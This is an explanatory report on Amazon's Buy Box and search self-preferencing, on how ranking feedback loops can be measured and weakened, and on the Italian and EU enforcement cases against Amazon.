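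An average preference can also hide differences between products and prices. Price records for a Breville electric cooker from September 2017 to December 2018 suggest that, when Amazon and an established independent seller charged the same price, Amazon was more likely to win the Buy Box below $250 and the independent seller was more likely to win it above $250. In four product categories over the same period, more independent sellers joined when Amazon's own prices were high. This counts against the idea that Amazon simply shuts its rivals out.

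A model based on the same records predicts that an established seller who undercut Amazon by a dollar would have won the Buy Box on 98 of 185 days, but that a seller with lower ratings who was only sometimes in stock would not have won it on any day, even at $20 below Amazon's price. If that holds for other products, a new seller can't win the Buy Box with a low price alone, and it is hard to earn the necessary ratings without already having the Buy Box.

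### Do favoured products sell less than their position predicts?

Outsiders can use an outcome test without listing everything customers care about. Suppose Amazon ranks kettles by how well it expects them to sell. Kettles in third place should then sell about equally well, whoever makes them. If Amazon's own kettles sell 30 a week from third place and other brands' kettles sell 60 there, Amazon has probably placed its own too high.

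Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, define a ranking as biased if it favours some products at the expense of customers and sellers as a whole. In simplified form, their test is:

log of sales = effect of position + effect of price + C, if the platform owns the product

A negative C means the platform's products sell less than others in the same position at the same price. The formula includes price because a platform might reasonably give a higher rank to a product that sells fewer copies but brings in more money.

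To compare the methods, Reimers and Waldfogel simulated platforms and set the bias of each one. Each platform had data on two features that affected a product's sales, but the tests that compare similar-looking products could use only one. Those tests gave the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 98% for the outcome test. When there was no bias, they were right only 13% of the time, because the hidden feature's effect was counted as bias. These percentages depend on how often the hidden feature differed between the platform's products and the rest. It differed in most of the simulated cases, and the outcome test is designed to handle that problem.

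They then applied both tests to Kindle Daily Deals, a page on which Amazon promotes about 50 e-books a day, including some from its own publishing arm. Between April and July 2022, Amazon's titles had an average position of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for other publishers'. C was −0.696, so Amazon's titles sold 50% fewer copies than others in the same position at the same price. The comparison of similar-looking books also showed a preference for Amazon's titles, which were placed about 24% higher than expected.

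Reimers and Waldfogel calculate that any Amazon title in second place or below should have been last. This sounds extreme partly because a book's position was only weakly related to its appeal, so a moderate gap in sales converts into a huge gap in position. The sales figures are also uncertain, because a data company estimated them from Amazon's bestseller ranks and they may not separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription. Kindle Unlimited included nearly all of Amazon's titles but only some of the others.

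Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, prefers outcome tests when researchers can reliably estimate how products would sell in other positions. The tests then show whether a platform ranks its own products where it would rank other sellers' products that are comparable, including in customer demand.

Amazon sometimes rotates the Buy Box between similar sellers, so researchers could compare purchases per visit when Ana holds it with purchases per visit when Ben does. But outsiders can't see how many people visit each page.

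A feedback loop could hide past favouritism from an outcome test. Suppose Amazon featured Ana unfairly for two years and she collected 5,000 ratings. If shoppers now choose her because of those ratings, her kettle will sell as well as its position predicts, and she will pass the test even though her popularity came from the earlier favouritism.

### The same product in two countries

A product sold in two countries has the same quality in both, so quality can't explain a difference in how Amazon treats it. Dendorfer and Seibel (*What's In the Box?*, 2025) used this idea to study the "Similar item to consider" box, which recommends an alternative to the product a shopper is viewing. They collected the US and Canadian pages for 14,610 products, including 632 from Amazon Basics, Amazon's largest own brand.

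| | US | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basics products recommended in a box | 77% | 82% |
| Other brands' products recommended in a box | 6% | 0% |
| Amazon Basics pages showing a box | 29% | 0% |
| Other brands' pages showing a box | 54% | 33% |

In Canada, Amazon recommended its own brand on rivals' pages but never recommended a rival on its own brand's pages. Prices and ratings were similar in the two countries compared, so they can't explain the complete absence of rivals from those pages. Faster delivery is also an unlikely explanation, because Amazon shipped every product whose shipper the researchers could identify.

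Dendorfer and Seibel measured the effect on sales using other brands' products that Amazon recommended in the US. In their 2025 draft, these products sold about 25% more in the US than similar products that Amazon did not recommend. In Canada, where Amazon did not recommend them, they sold 3% less than the same comparison group. Their relative sales were therefore 22% lower without the recommendation (0.97 / 1.25 = 0.78). The current summary of *What's in the Box?* halves this estimate to 11%.

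The comparison assumes that Amazon's choice of products to recommend in the US is unrelated to how much better they would have sold there than in Canada without the box. If Amazon picked products that were especially popular with Americans, those products would have sold relatively worse in Canada even without the box, and the estimate would be too high. It could also be too low, because the comparison products also compete with an Amazon Basics range that gets extra promotion in Canada. The sales figures are rough, since Amazon shows only labels such as "700+ bought in the past month", and only on some pages.

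Dendorfer and Seibel found no significant gain for the Amazon Basics products whose pages lost the box, though there may have been too few of them to detect one. They suspect that Amazon held back in the US because regulators were watching it more closely there, or that it had more reason to promote its brand in Canada, where the brand was less popular.

### Recomputing the score from raw ratings

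Dash and colleagues restored struck-out complaints and compared each seller's score with and without them, so they didn't need to know whether FBA sellers delivered faster. This comparison isolates the adjustment's effect on the score, but it doesn't show how much the adjustment affects the Buy Box.

The strike-through raised the median US FBA seller's share of positive ratings by 11 percentage points. In Raval's US results, an increase of that size improves an FBA offer's chances of winning the Buy Box about as much as a 1.7% price cut. Using FBA had a much larger effect, since a perfect US seller could charge 37% more with it than without it. The strike-through policy therefore probably has a small direct effect on who wins the Buy Box, unless Amazon uses hidden metrics that respond more strongly to struck-out complaints.

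### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no favouritism in Amazon's search results in Germany, France and the UK. They estimated each product's visibility across the whole store, rather than its position in selected searches. For each search term, they multiplied the number of searches by the share of clicks that the product's position would normally get, then added up the results for all terms.

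The two measures can give opposite results for the same product. Suppose Amazon's own kettle comes first for "cheap kettle", which people search for 1,000 times a month, but doesn't appear for "kettle", which has 20,000 searches. A rival's kettle comes third for both. If first place gets 30% of clicks and third place gets 10%, Amazon's kettle has a visibility of 300 and the rival's has 2,100. Someone who checked only "cheap kettle" would conclude that Amazon favours itself, although the rival's kettle is seven times as visible.

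In one study, Jürgensmeier and Skiera tested whether a product became more visible in search when Amazon held its Buy Box than when an independent seller did. They found a significant difference in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where Amazon had a 4.9% advantage. In another study, they compared Amazon Basics with similar private-label products from independent sellers and found that the Amazon products were 46% to 50% less visible.

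These findings are good evidence against a general preference for Amazon in those search results, but they don't contradict Raval. Jürgensmeier and Skiera took the Buy Box winner as given, while Raval studied how Amazon chose that winner. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also adjusted for sales rank, Prime delivery and seller ratings. If earlier favouritism by Amazon had increased a product's sales, and those sales had made it more visible, adjusting for sales would remove that part of the advantage from the estimate. The adjustment is therefore sensible for testing whether Amazon gives its own products extra visibility today, but it may remove the effect of a feedback loop.

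There is a similar disagreement about Prime delivery. In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's survey of 300 British shoppers, 58% said that Prime shipping influenced their choices, so it is reasonable to count Prime as a merit. But independent sellers usually get Prime through FBA, so adjusting for Prime can also hide a preference for Amazon's own delivery service.

### Why a snapshot can't show a loop

Even a perfect measure of favouritism at one moment would not show how it arose. If Ana leads by 20 points, she may have a fixed advantage of 20 points and no loop, or a fixed advantage of 2 points and a loop strength of 0.9. The US–Canada comparison has the same limit, because an 11% loss could have been that large from the start or grown over several years.

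Comparing two snapshots of a marketplace doesn't necessarily distinguish favouritism from better service. The Markup's *When Amazon Takes the Buy Box, It Doesn't Give It Up* (2021) reports that about nine in ten Buy Box winners in its sample used Amazon's shipping. Three months later, fewer than 8% of products had switched between Amazon's shipping and other shipping. A feedback loop that had already settled would produce this stability, but so would a fixed advantage or better service. The winning seller may change more often than the type of shipping, since Jürgensmeier and Skiera cite an estimate that the Buy Box changes seller every 82 hours on average.

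A snapshot can, however, give a rough estimate of the strength of one link in a loop. In Raval's model, an offer's chance of winning is proportional to the seller's number of ratings raised to a power. As in the experiment with AI shoppers, this power is the urn model's p if ratings grow in line with sales. The power is only about 0.09 for FBA sellers and 0.06 for merchant-fulfilled sellers, so doubling an FBA seller's ratings would raise the odds of beating a given rival by less than 7%. If Ana had a lasting advantage that doubled her sales relative to Ben's, this link would raise that multiple only to about 2.1.

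This is evidence against a strong loop through the number of ratings, at least in the Buy Box. But Raval compared different sellers at one time rather than tracking how each seller's chances changed as ratings accumulated. Sellers with many ratings may differ from others in ways the model doesn't include, and a loop could also run through prices, investment or Amazon's weights.

### Following products through a change

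To show a feedback loop, outsiders need to observe a change in exposure and record what happens afterwards. Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026), in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*, studied what happens when Amazon removes the Buy Box from a product page and makes shoppers open a list of offers instead. They checked 17,754 US products every hour for eight weeks in 2024.

The causes of removal mostly fitted Amazon's explanation that it removes the box when there is no good offer. If the featured seller left and nobody else had an equally good offer, the chance of removal rose by 4.8 percentage points, about 60 times the usual risk. It rose by 4.3 points if the featured seller raised the price by at least 10%, but by only 0.2 points if Walmart was cheaper. If Amazon was one of the sellers, it was less likely to remove the box. That could be favouritism, or Amazon may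 consider its own offers reliable.

To measure the effects, the researchers compared products that lost the box with products that had the same recent history but kept it. The products that lost it dropped in the search results by 18% of the page's length within an hour, and by 29% after two days. Their advertisements disappeared from search within 12 hours. After two days, their sales ranks were 12% worse, give or take about 5 points.

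This study comes closer than a snapshot to tracing a feedback loop, because it shows that sellers who lose exposure in one place then lose it in others, and that lower sales follow. The estimates cover cases in which the featured seller had left, and that departure could reduce sales even if the box stayed. Gleason and colleagues tried to account for this by matching on earlier offers, prices and sales, but they could not see stock levels or returns.

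The researchers followed the products only while the box was missing. Finding out whether the lost sales caused further damage would require tracking the products after the box returned. If they quickly recovered their old positions, any feedback loop would be weak. If they stayed below comparison products with the same offers and prices, the lost sales had probably harmed their later ranking.

Gleason and colleagues also cite a figure of 98% for the share of Amazon's US sales that go through the Buy Box, well above the 80% estimate used earlier. The figure comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is suing Amazon. If it is right, very few sales depend on shoppers comparing the full list of offers, so a strong feedback loop would have to work mainly through Amazon's choice of seller.

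### Using a rule change

A change in Amazon's rules can affect many sellers at once and last long enough for a feedback loop to develop. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) studies one such change using over 8 million search results from 22 Amazon stores. In September 2023, the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which brought it under stricter rules. Shortly afterwards, the advantage of Amazon's own products fell from 30 search positions to 20, while other major brands' positions did not change.

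The products are unlikely to have become worse within weeks, so the drop suggests that Amazon had been giving them help that it could withdraw. But Waldfogel notes that the drop also appeared outside Europe, including in the US. The FTC had sued Amazon that September, so it is hard to tell which event prompted the change, and there was no unaffected store to use as a comparison. Reimers and Waldfogel report that the prices of Amazon's brands did not change relative to those of other products, so there is no sign that Amazon tried to win back the lost exposure with discounts.

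Before-and-after studies can mislead when a change affects more than the ranking. Shakhgildyan (2026) studied an agreement between Apple and Amazon that drove independent resellers of Apple products out of Amazon's store. Amazon's share of Buy Boxes for Apple products rose from nearly zero to more than 55%, and Buy Box prices rose by 15% to 25% relative to other products. But the average number of sellers per iPad also fell by 90%. With so few rivals, Amazon would have won the Buy Box more often even if the algorithm had treated all sellers alike.

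Amazon's removal of the Buy Box eligibility check in 2026 offers a better comparison, because it happened on different dates in different stores. Researchers could compare how sellers who had failed the check performed in stores that had already dropped it and in stores that still used it. Amazon doesn't publish which sellers failed, but those whose offers were cheap and in stock yet never won the Buy Box are likely candidates.

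The invented figures below show the average weekly orders of such sellers.

| | Before the change | One month after | Four months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores without the check | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Stores still using the check | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 | 11 |

The second row shows how much orders would have grown anyway, for example because of Christmas. Subtracting it leaves a gain of six orders after one month. If the sellers received only a fixed advantage, the gain should stay near six. An increase to 11 under the same rules would suggest that early orders were leading to later ones.

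A growing gain could have other causes, such as sellers slowly noticing the change and ordering more stock. Researchers would therefore need weekly records of prices, stock, ratings and Buy Box wins. If sellers' ratings rose before their share of Buy Box wins did, while prices and stock stayed level, a loop would be the more likely explanation. Gleason and colleagues published their data-collection software, which cost $8 a day to run, but a study of this change would also need records from before July 2026.

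Amazon chose the order of the stores, so the different dates don't make this a randomised experiment. Many sellers also operate in several stores, so profits from one could pay for lower prices in another. On 31 August, Amazon also began to block individual offers that broke performance limits, which could affect the same sellers. Once every store has dropped the check, no unchanged stores will be left for comparison.

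By early December, the EU and UK stores had used the new rule for about four and a half months, enough to cover two full 60-day scoring periods. But if a feedback loop operates through a seller's record over the past 12 months, its full effect won't appear before July 2027.

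## What weakens a loop, and what does it cost?

A platform that finds a loop can weaken it by changing how it calculates scores, how much exposure depends on them, or what the system learns from the resulting sales. All of these changes have drawbacks. Buyers may get worse matches for a while, established sellers may lose orders, or the platform may lose income.

### One counting rule for every seller

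Applying one rule to all sellers, either counting every complaint or excluding delivery complaints, would end the fixed advantage that Dash and colleagues measured. But counting every complaint holds Ana responsible for Amazon's late deliveries. Excluding delivery complaints gives Ben no credit for paying for a more reliable courier, and buyers can't see which offers tend to arrive late.

Two separate scores would avoid both problems. A seller score would cover wrong, faulty or misdescribed goods, and a delivery score would cover late and missing parcels, whoever carried them. Ana and Ben, whose only fault is that one kettle in ten arrives late, would each get 100% for selling and 90% for delivery. Amazon could use the seller score to decide on suspensions and both scores to choose the default offer.

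The main drawback is having to sort the complaints, since buyers rarely know who damaged a parcel. Amazon already collects reasons for low ratings, which would help, but sellers would have a strong motive to dispute each decision.

A uniform rule also would not undo the orders Ana has already won. Amazon could recalculate her old percentage, but she would keep the extra ratings she gained from her inflated score.

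### Ratings that start from an average

Early luck can start a loop even under a fair counting rule. A platform can reduce its effect by treating each new seller as if they already had some average ratings. Statisticians call this starting assumption a prior:

adjusted share = (average share × prior weight + positive ratings) ÷ (prior weight + all ratings)

The prior weight is the number of imaginary ratings the platform adds to each seller's record. Suppose the average seller has 85% positive ratings and the platform uses a weight of 20, so 17 of the imaginary ratings are positive. A newcomer with three positive ratings out of three gets (17 + 3) ÷ (20 + 3), or 87%. An established seller with 270 out of 300 gets (17 + 270) ÷ (20 + 300), or 90%.

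| Seller's record | Plain share | Prior weight 20 | Prior weight 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 positive out of 3 | 100% | 87% | 85% |
| 2 positive out of 3 | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| 270 positive out of 300 | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 15 positive out of 30 | 50% | 64% | 80% |

With plain shares, a single bad rating separates the two newcomers by 33 points. A prior weight of 20 cuts that to four points and puts the established seller ahead of both. But the strong prior also makes a seller who disappoints half of all buyers look only slightly below average, as the last row shows.

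A higher weight also makes good new sellers wait longer for recognition. A new seller whose ratings are all positive needs ten of them to overtake the established seller at a weight of 20, and 51 at a weight of 200. If the platform features only the top scorer, the new seller may never get that many.

Ma and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated market based on data from a video platform. The market offered five products at a time, and each was replaced after about 100 purchases on average. They measured unfairness by how much sales varied among equally good products, and efficiency by how close buyers came to always getting the best product available.

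Moving from plain averages to a weak prior reduced unfairness by 30% and efficiency by 10%. The strongest prior made the ratings almost irrelevant. Products of equal quality then sold about equally well, but bad products also sold about as well as good ones, and the loss from choosing inferior products almost tripled.

Ma and colleagues also tracked the best quarter of products in the simulation after their first four purchases. Under the weak prior, those that pleased all four buyers went on to sell more than six times as often as those that pleased only one. Under the strongest prior, this difference disappeared. A weak prior therefore preserves much of the benefit of early luck. The simulation did not include how real people would react, and buyers who noticed that ratings had become uninformative might ignore them.

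### A share of exposure for untested options

Exploration means showing options that don't have the highest score, to learn how good they are. In its simplest form, the platform shows a randomly chosen option on, say, 5% of visits and the highest-scoring option on the rest.

Suppose the leading kettle seller satisfies 90% of buyers and untested sellers satisfy 80% on average. If the platform sends ten of its 200 weekly buyers to an untested seller, on average one more buyer a week is disappointed than if all 200 had gone to the leader. If the platform eventually finds a seller who satisfies 95%, making that seller the default could satisfy up to ten more buyers a week.

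Finding that seller takes time. The platform needs roughly 240 ratings to distinguish a 95% seller from a 90% one reliably. Collecting them takes 24 weeks if one newcomer gets all ten weekly exploratory orders, and more than four years if ten newcomers share them. Large platforms face the same problem. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes dividing billions of exploratory showings among millions of new items.

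Exploration, which assigns some exposure at random, weakens the loop because that exposure doesn't depend on the score. If 10% of exposure is random and the rest works as before, the loop strength falls by 10%. A fall from 0.9 to 0.81 nearly halves the final gap, from ten times the adjustment to about five, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 barely changes it. A loop strength of 1.1 would fall to 0.99, which is enough to stop the gap from growing without limit.

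However, it does nothing about a biased counting rule. In the table below, Ana starts 20 points ahead of Ben on a 100-point scale, and a rule adds two points to her lead each period.

| Ana's lead | Loop strength 0.9: after 10 periods | Eventually | Loop strength 1: after 10 periods | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Same counting rule for both | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
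| 10% random exposure | 12 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Both remedies | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

When the loop strength is 1, neither the uniform rule nor random exposure closes the gap by itself. The uniform rule stops adding to Ana's lead, but she keeps the advantage of the ratings she has already accumulated. Random exposure makes old advantages fade, but the biased rule keeps creating new ones.

### What happened when platforms boosted newcomers?

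In *Cold Start to Improve Market Thickness on Online Advertising Platforms*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of exploration. They worked with a large video-sharing platform, where advertisers often gave up if a new advertisement did badly in its first few days. Their algorithm gave new advertisements a small random share of exposure and added a hidden amount to their bids for space.

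The experiment randomised both users and advertisements, because randomising only one side could misjudge the effect by up to 120%. The algorithm raised the rate of successful starts by 62% and cut short-term revenue by 0.7%. The number of advertisements competing for space rose by about 3%. Using simulations, the researchers estimated that long-term revenue would rise by at least 5%, but they assumed that advertisers would behave the same way if the platform used the algorithm everywhere.

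*AliBoost* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective method that Alibaba uses. A new product gets a limited number of extra showings. If its click rate beats its category's average by a set margin, it moves to a stage with more showings and a higher threshold. Otherwise, the boost ends.

The share of new products with fewer than ten daily views after a month fell from 41% to 25%. Compared with a group without the system, the total value of the platform's sales rose by 4.7%. Clicks on products up to three days old rose by 8%, and clicks on those up to 180 days old rose by 76%.

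That growing gain suggests Alibaba is using a feedback loop to help newcomers, although some older products may also have received further boosts as they moved up the stages. Either way, the boost gives more products a chance to benefit from the loop without weakening it.

The exit rule limits the harm to shoppers. When Alibaba removed it, click rates on new products fell by 6% and the number that became popular fell by 12%. But a strict threshold can reject good products. Suppose a product's true click rate is 5% and it needs at least 4.8% to keep its boost. After 100 views, there is a 44% chance that it will have four clicks or fewer and lose the boost.

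Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, has used a gentler rule in part of its system. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, give each item a bonus that shrinks as people see it:

bonus = a ÷ √(1 + c × number of showings)

Here a sets the size of the bonus and c sets how fast it fades. If a is 1 and c is 0.01, the bonus starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after 300 showings and reaches 0.1 after 9,900. Newcomers therefore get help with no fixed end date.

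Pinterest can't test every item, so it first chooses promising ones with a formula like the one for prior-weighted ratings. It stops exploring an item once the item has enough positive reactions, or once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low. Over about two years, the whole set of changes increased showings of new content by 350%. The number of successful content providers rose by 99% from one year to the next, though other changes may have contributed.

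Pinterest also kept a group of users on older content only, to check whether new content was worth finding. The gain in successful visits from new content was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), an earlier study of a short-video platform, reports that exploration widened the range of videos people could discover and improved their experience in the long run.

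These results concern videos, advertisements and individual products more than sellers. In an experiment on AliExpress, Bai and colleagues (2020) gave extra orders to new exporters at random and found that accumulated sales could make a seller more visible, but the large number of competing sellers weakened this effect. A boost that helps a few newcomers may help much less when thousands receive it, because they compete for the same places in the ranking.

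Boosting some sellers also takes exposure from others. Stanton and colleagues warn that pushing down sellers who earned their rank can be unfair to them and give shoppers worse results. They add that a platform has to consider how much traffic each search gets. If new sellers come first for a rare search and established sellers come first for a common one, the newcomers get few views even though the split looks balanced.

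### Correcting clicks for placement

A system can also stop treating the effects of its own choices as evidence of quality. To correct for placement, it divides an item's clicks by the share of first-place clicks that its position normally gets. In the earlier example, the second-place item's 57 clicks become 57 ÷ 0.57, or 100, the same as for an equally good item in first place.

The platform can measure the effect of position by randomly swapping items for a small share of visitors, who then see a slightly worse order. If the platform wrongly assumes that second place gets 70% as many clicks as first, the corrected figure for the second item is only 81, so it still looks worse than the equally good item above it and stays in second place.

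Correcting for position also magnifies random variation in clicks. Suppose an item would get 100 clicks from 1,000 showings in first place. With the same number of showings in tenth place, it would get about 16 clicks, and the corrected total would typically be off by about 25, compared with about 9 in first place. A seller who has never held the Buy Box has no clicks there to correct.

### Causal reweighting

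Krauth and colleagues extend the same idea from positions to recommendations. Their method, called causal adjustment for feedback loops, gives more weight to reactions to items that the system was unlikely to show. In its simplest form, each observation gets a weight of:

1 ÷ the probability that the system would show this item to this user at that time

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of recommending a drama and a 10% chance of a science fiction film. After 1,000 recommendations, it has about 900 reactions to dramas and 100 to science fiction. Each drama reaction gets a weight of about 1.11 and each science fiction reaction a weight of 10, so both genres have a total weight of 1,000. The system then learns roughly as if it had chosen the genres at random.

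The method needs accurate records of those probabilities. It assumes that recommending one item doesn't affect ratings of others in the same round, and that a user's response to an item stays the same over time. It also requires every item to have had some chance of reaching every user at least once. Simpler versions require that chance in every round, which rules out systems that never recommend the same item twice.

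In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the method had a mean squared error of 1.818, which is 9% lower than the 2.001 without correction. An earlier correction had an error of 1.896. In two other simulations, the method made users' recommendations less alike in the first and more alike in the second. Training on randomly chosen items also made them more alike in the second, so the feedback loop probably had not caused the similarity there.

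These gains come from simulated systems and depend on strong assumptions. If recommendations change people's tastes, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues, people's responses don't stay the same. Reweighting also can't correct the recommender that stopped recommending science fiction, because there are no new reactions to reweight.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, use a different causal method to stop recommendations from narrowing. They prove that narrowing can become permanent in a simple model, where a system stores a user's most recent choices and recommends only items from the same groups. If the user always accepts the recommendations, the stored choices will eventually all come from one group, and the system will never recommend items from any other. A user who sometimes chooses independently of the recommendations can get out of this state.

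Their method first estimates how much a user would like an item if the system showed it, adjusting for the history that influenced both the recommendation and the reaction. It then uses counterfactual reasoning, which estimates what would happen in a situation that did not occur, to keep the recommendations from narrowing. The adjustment depends on a correct diagram of what causes what, including the assumption that past recommendations affect the next one through the user's recorded history. In tests on two real datasets, the method preserved variety better than the alternatives and was about as accurate as the underlying systems.

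Newer work from Pinterest suggests that correcting the data is not enough in practice. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that when a model badly underestimates new content, it shows too little of that content for repeating or reweighting the few examples to solve the problem. Pinterest therefore combines exploration with changes to the model. During training, it randomly hides an item's past popularity so that the model learns to rely more on the content itself.

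On one part of the site, changes to the information used for ranking raised positive reactions to little-seen items by 19%, while the shrinking bonus raised them by 3%. The figures come from separate launches, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a less biased model can reduce the need to show people uncertain items.

### When the platform profits from the imbalance

Ye and colleagues' algorithm was expected to bring the platform more advertisers and more revenue later, so the platform had its own reason to use it. Amazon would get no such benefit from a uniform counting rule. If Amazon earns $3 more from an FBA order and the rule moves 20 orders a week from Ana to Ben, Amazon loses $60 a week even if buyers are just as satisfied.

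Jin and Sun (2025), in *Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms*, found signs that a large Chinese marketplace explored too little. Of every 10,000 new sellers in 2019, about 5,000 received any visitors, 1,500 made a sale and 43 counted as small or medium-sized businesses a year later. Shoppers who looked at products from both new and established sellers were 1.3 percentage points more likely to buy from the new ones, compared with a purchase rate of 17% for established sellers. The difference was 0.3 points after adjusting for features such as price and rating. Purchases in searches that included new sellers were also returned slightly less often.

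More exposure for newcomers might therefore not have made shoppers worse off. But the newcomers that shoppers found may have been better than the ones they didn't, so showing newcomers at random might not work as well.

The marketplace gets about 80% of its revenue from advertising, which gives it a reason to sell exposure rather than give it away. Letting newcomers buy exposure seems to help little. Only 7% of new sellers advertised in their first year. Free training for more than two million new sellers increased their advertising by 2.3% and their traffic by 1.3%, but had almost no effect on the signs of too little exploration.

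Lower fees are another option, but their effect depends on who pays for them. In *The Cost of the Cold-Start Problem on Airbnb*, Seibel simulated a fee cut for new listings in Manhattan. When Airbnb bore the cost, total welfare rose, but guests did not learn about new listings any faster. When hosts bore it, guests learned faster, which raised their welfare by up to 5%. A platform may therefore be able to help newcomers without losing income.

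A platform can also build its preference for one group into a remedy, for example by exploring only new FBA sellers or by using a separate prior for each group. Suppose Amazon based its priors on the US shares of positive ratings reported earlier, 97.4% for FBA sellers as displayed and 89.6% for merchant-fulfilled sellers. With a prior weight of 20 and three ratings, all positive, a new FBA seller would score 98% and a new merchant-fulfilled seller 91%. The old counting rule would then help FBA sellers from their first day, even if Amazon had stopped striking out complaints.

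Outsiders can check some remedies more easily than others. Anyone who collects public ratings can recalculate sellers' scores to test whether the platform applies a uniform counting rule. They could test a prior the same way if the platform published its average and weight. Only the platform can see how much exposure it gives at random or how it weights its training data. If it profits from the favoured group, outsiders have little reason to trust a promise to increase random exposure or correct those weights unless someone independent can inspect the records.

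## What have authorities required of platforms?

In December 2021, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, announced that Amazon had abused a dominant position. It fined five of the group's companies €1.128 billion, ordered changes, and appointed a monitoring trustee to review them. Other authorities have since obtained promises from Amazon, written new rules on ranking, or gone to court.

### What was unlawful in Italy

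The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) fined Amazon over €1.128 billion, according to its English press release, *Amazon fined over € 1,128 billion for abusing its dominant position* (2021), whose title uses the Italian decimal comma. The authority found that Amazon dominated the Italian market for marketplace services and used that position to push sellers towards Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA), its logistics service. Amazon reserved for FBA users a set of benefits that sellers needed to be visible and to increase their sales. The authority considered the Prime label the most important of these benefits.

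The authority treated the exemption from seller metrics as one of several benefits that Amazon tied to Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA), so it did not have to work out how many sales the exemption alone had shifted.

Although merchant-fulfilled sellers like Ben lost visibility, the case rested mainly on harm to rival logistics companies and rival marketplaces. The logistics companies could not offer sellers a service comparable to FBA, because even perfect deliveries would not have brought the same benefits on Amazon. The marketplaces suffered because sellers who kept stock in Amazon's warehouses had to pay for a second warehouse to sell elsewhere.

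The authority found that Amazon's conduct discouraged sellers from using rival sites and strengthened Amazon's position. Suppose Ben moves his Amazon stock to FBA and needs separate storage, at €100 a month, for the 20 kettles he sells each month on a rival site. If he earns €4 on each before storage, he loses €20 a month there, so he leaves. The site's shoppers then have one fewer seller to choose from, and if some of them leave too, other sellers have less reason to stay. That would be a feedback loop between marketplaces, separate from any loop in sellers' scores. The authority's finding did not depend on how strong such a loop might be.

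The AGCM called the conduct self-preferencing. In *The Italian Competition Authority's Decision in the Amazon Logistics Case*, Lombardi doubts that the term fully explains it. Amazon was helping independent sellers who bought its logistics service, and both Ana and Ben are independent sellers. The case therefore resembles tying, in which a company makes customers take one service to get another.

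### Amazon's defence and the order

Amazon argued that FBA was optional, that sellers should answer only for what they control, and that small businesses had many ways to sell, online and offline. Retail Systems' *Amazon fined €1.2bn by Italian antitrust watchdog* quotes a spokesperson calling the fine and remedies "unjustified and disproportionate". The other shops are evidence against Amazon's dominance, but they are a weaker answer to the complaint about warehouses, because the authority argued that FBA made those shops more expensive to use.

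The order required Amazon to:

- give the same sales benefits and visibility to every independent seller who meets fair and non-discriminatory delivery standards, at the level of service Amazon wants for Prime members
- define those standards and publish them
- stop negotiating rates and other terms with carriers on behalf of sellers outside FBA, starting one year after the decision

The last requirement lets a seller such as Ben make his own deal with a carrier and still qualify for Prime. In the invented example of the Italian scoring formula, the Prime badge closed most of the gap between him and Ana.

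The Italian Competition Authority's summary of the order does not mention the seller metrics separately. Giving sellers equal benefits seems to require treating them equally in the metrics too, but the summary does not specify how Amazon should do this.

### The court cut the fine and upheld the finding

Amazon challenged the decision in the regional administrative court for Lazio, which ruled on 2 September 2025. Reuters' *Italian court cuts 1.1-billion-euro antitrust fine on Amazon* reports that the court upheld the authority's main findings but ordered a smaller fine.

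According to *Abuse of dominant position and self-preferencing*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court agreed that Amazon had used its strength in one market to restrict competition in a related one, and that the abuse was very serious. Amazon had argued that Italy could not act because the European Commission was already investigating the same matter. The court rejected this argument because the Commission's investigation left out Italy and had ended in voluntary commitments.

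The authority had started from a base fine of €752.4 million and added 50%, the most its guidelines allow for a company with a very large worldwide turnover:

€752.4 million × 1.5 = €1,128.6 million

The court accepted the base amount of the fine but removed the increase, because the authority had pointed to Amazon's turnover without explaining why the maximum was proportionate. The reduction did not reflect doubts about the abuse.

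In January 2026 the AGCM published the recalculated fine of €752,397,437.55. It said that recalculating the fine did not mean accepting the judgment, and reserved the right to appeal. *Amazon to appeal against Italian fine, even after it was cut* (Segreti, 2026) cites an Italian newspaper report that both sides would appeal. Amazon had filed its appeal by 12 February, according to *Amazon files appeal against reduced €752 million Italian antitrust fine* (Boyce, 2026).

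The outcome may depend on whether the authority brought its charges in time. La Repubblica's *Maxi multa contro Amazon* reports that Italy's Constitutional Court will rule on a very large fine against Amazon. Amazon argued that the charges came too late, although the EU's Court of Justice considers the 90-day limit too rigid. The article's summary does not identify the fine, but this case is the most likely candidate. If Amazon won on timing, the decision could be overturned without any higher court disagreeing with the authority about FBA. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final judgment.

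### What Amazon promised the European Commission

On 20 December 2022 the European Commission made commitments from Amazon legally binding and closed its investigations. Its preliminary view was that Amazon's rules for the Buy Box and Prime unduly favoured Amazon's retail arm and sellers who used its logistics. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission did not have to prove this, and Amazon did not admit breaking the law.

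| Subject | Amazon's promise | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Buy Box winner | Treat all sellers equally when ranking their offers | 5 years |
| Second offer | Show a second offer if it differs enough from the first in price, delivery or both | 7 years |
| Prime | Set non-discriminatory conditions for sellers and let them choose their own carriers | 7 years |

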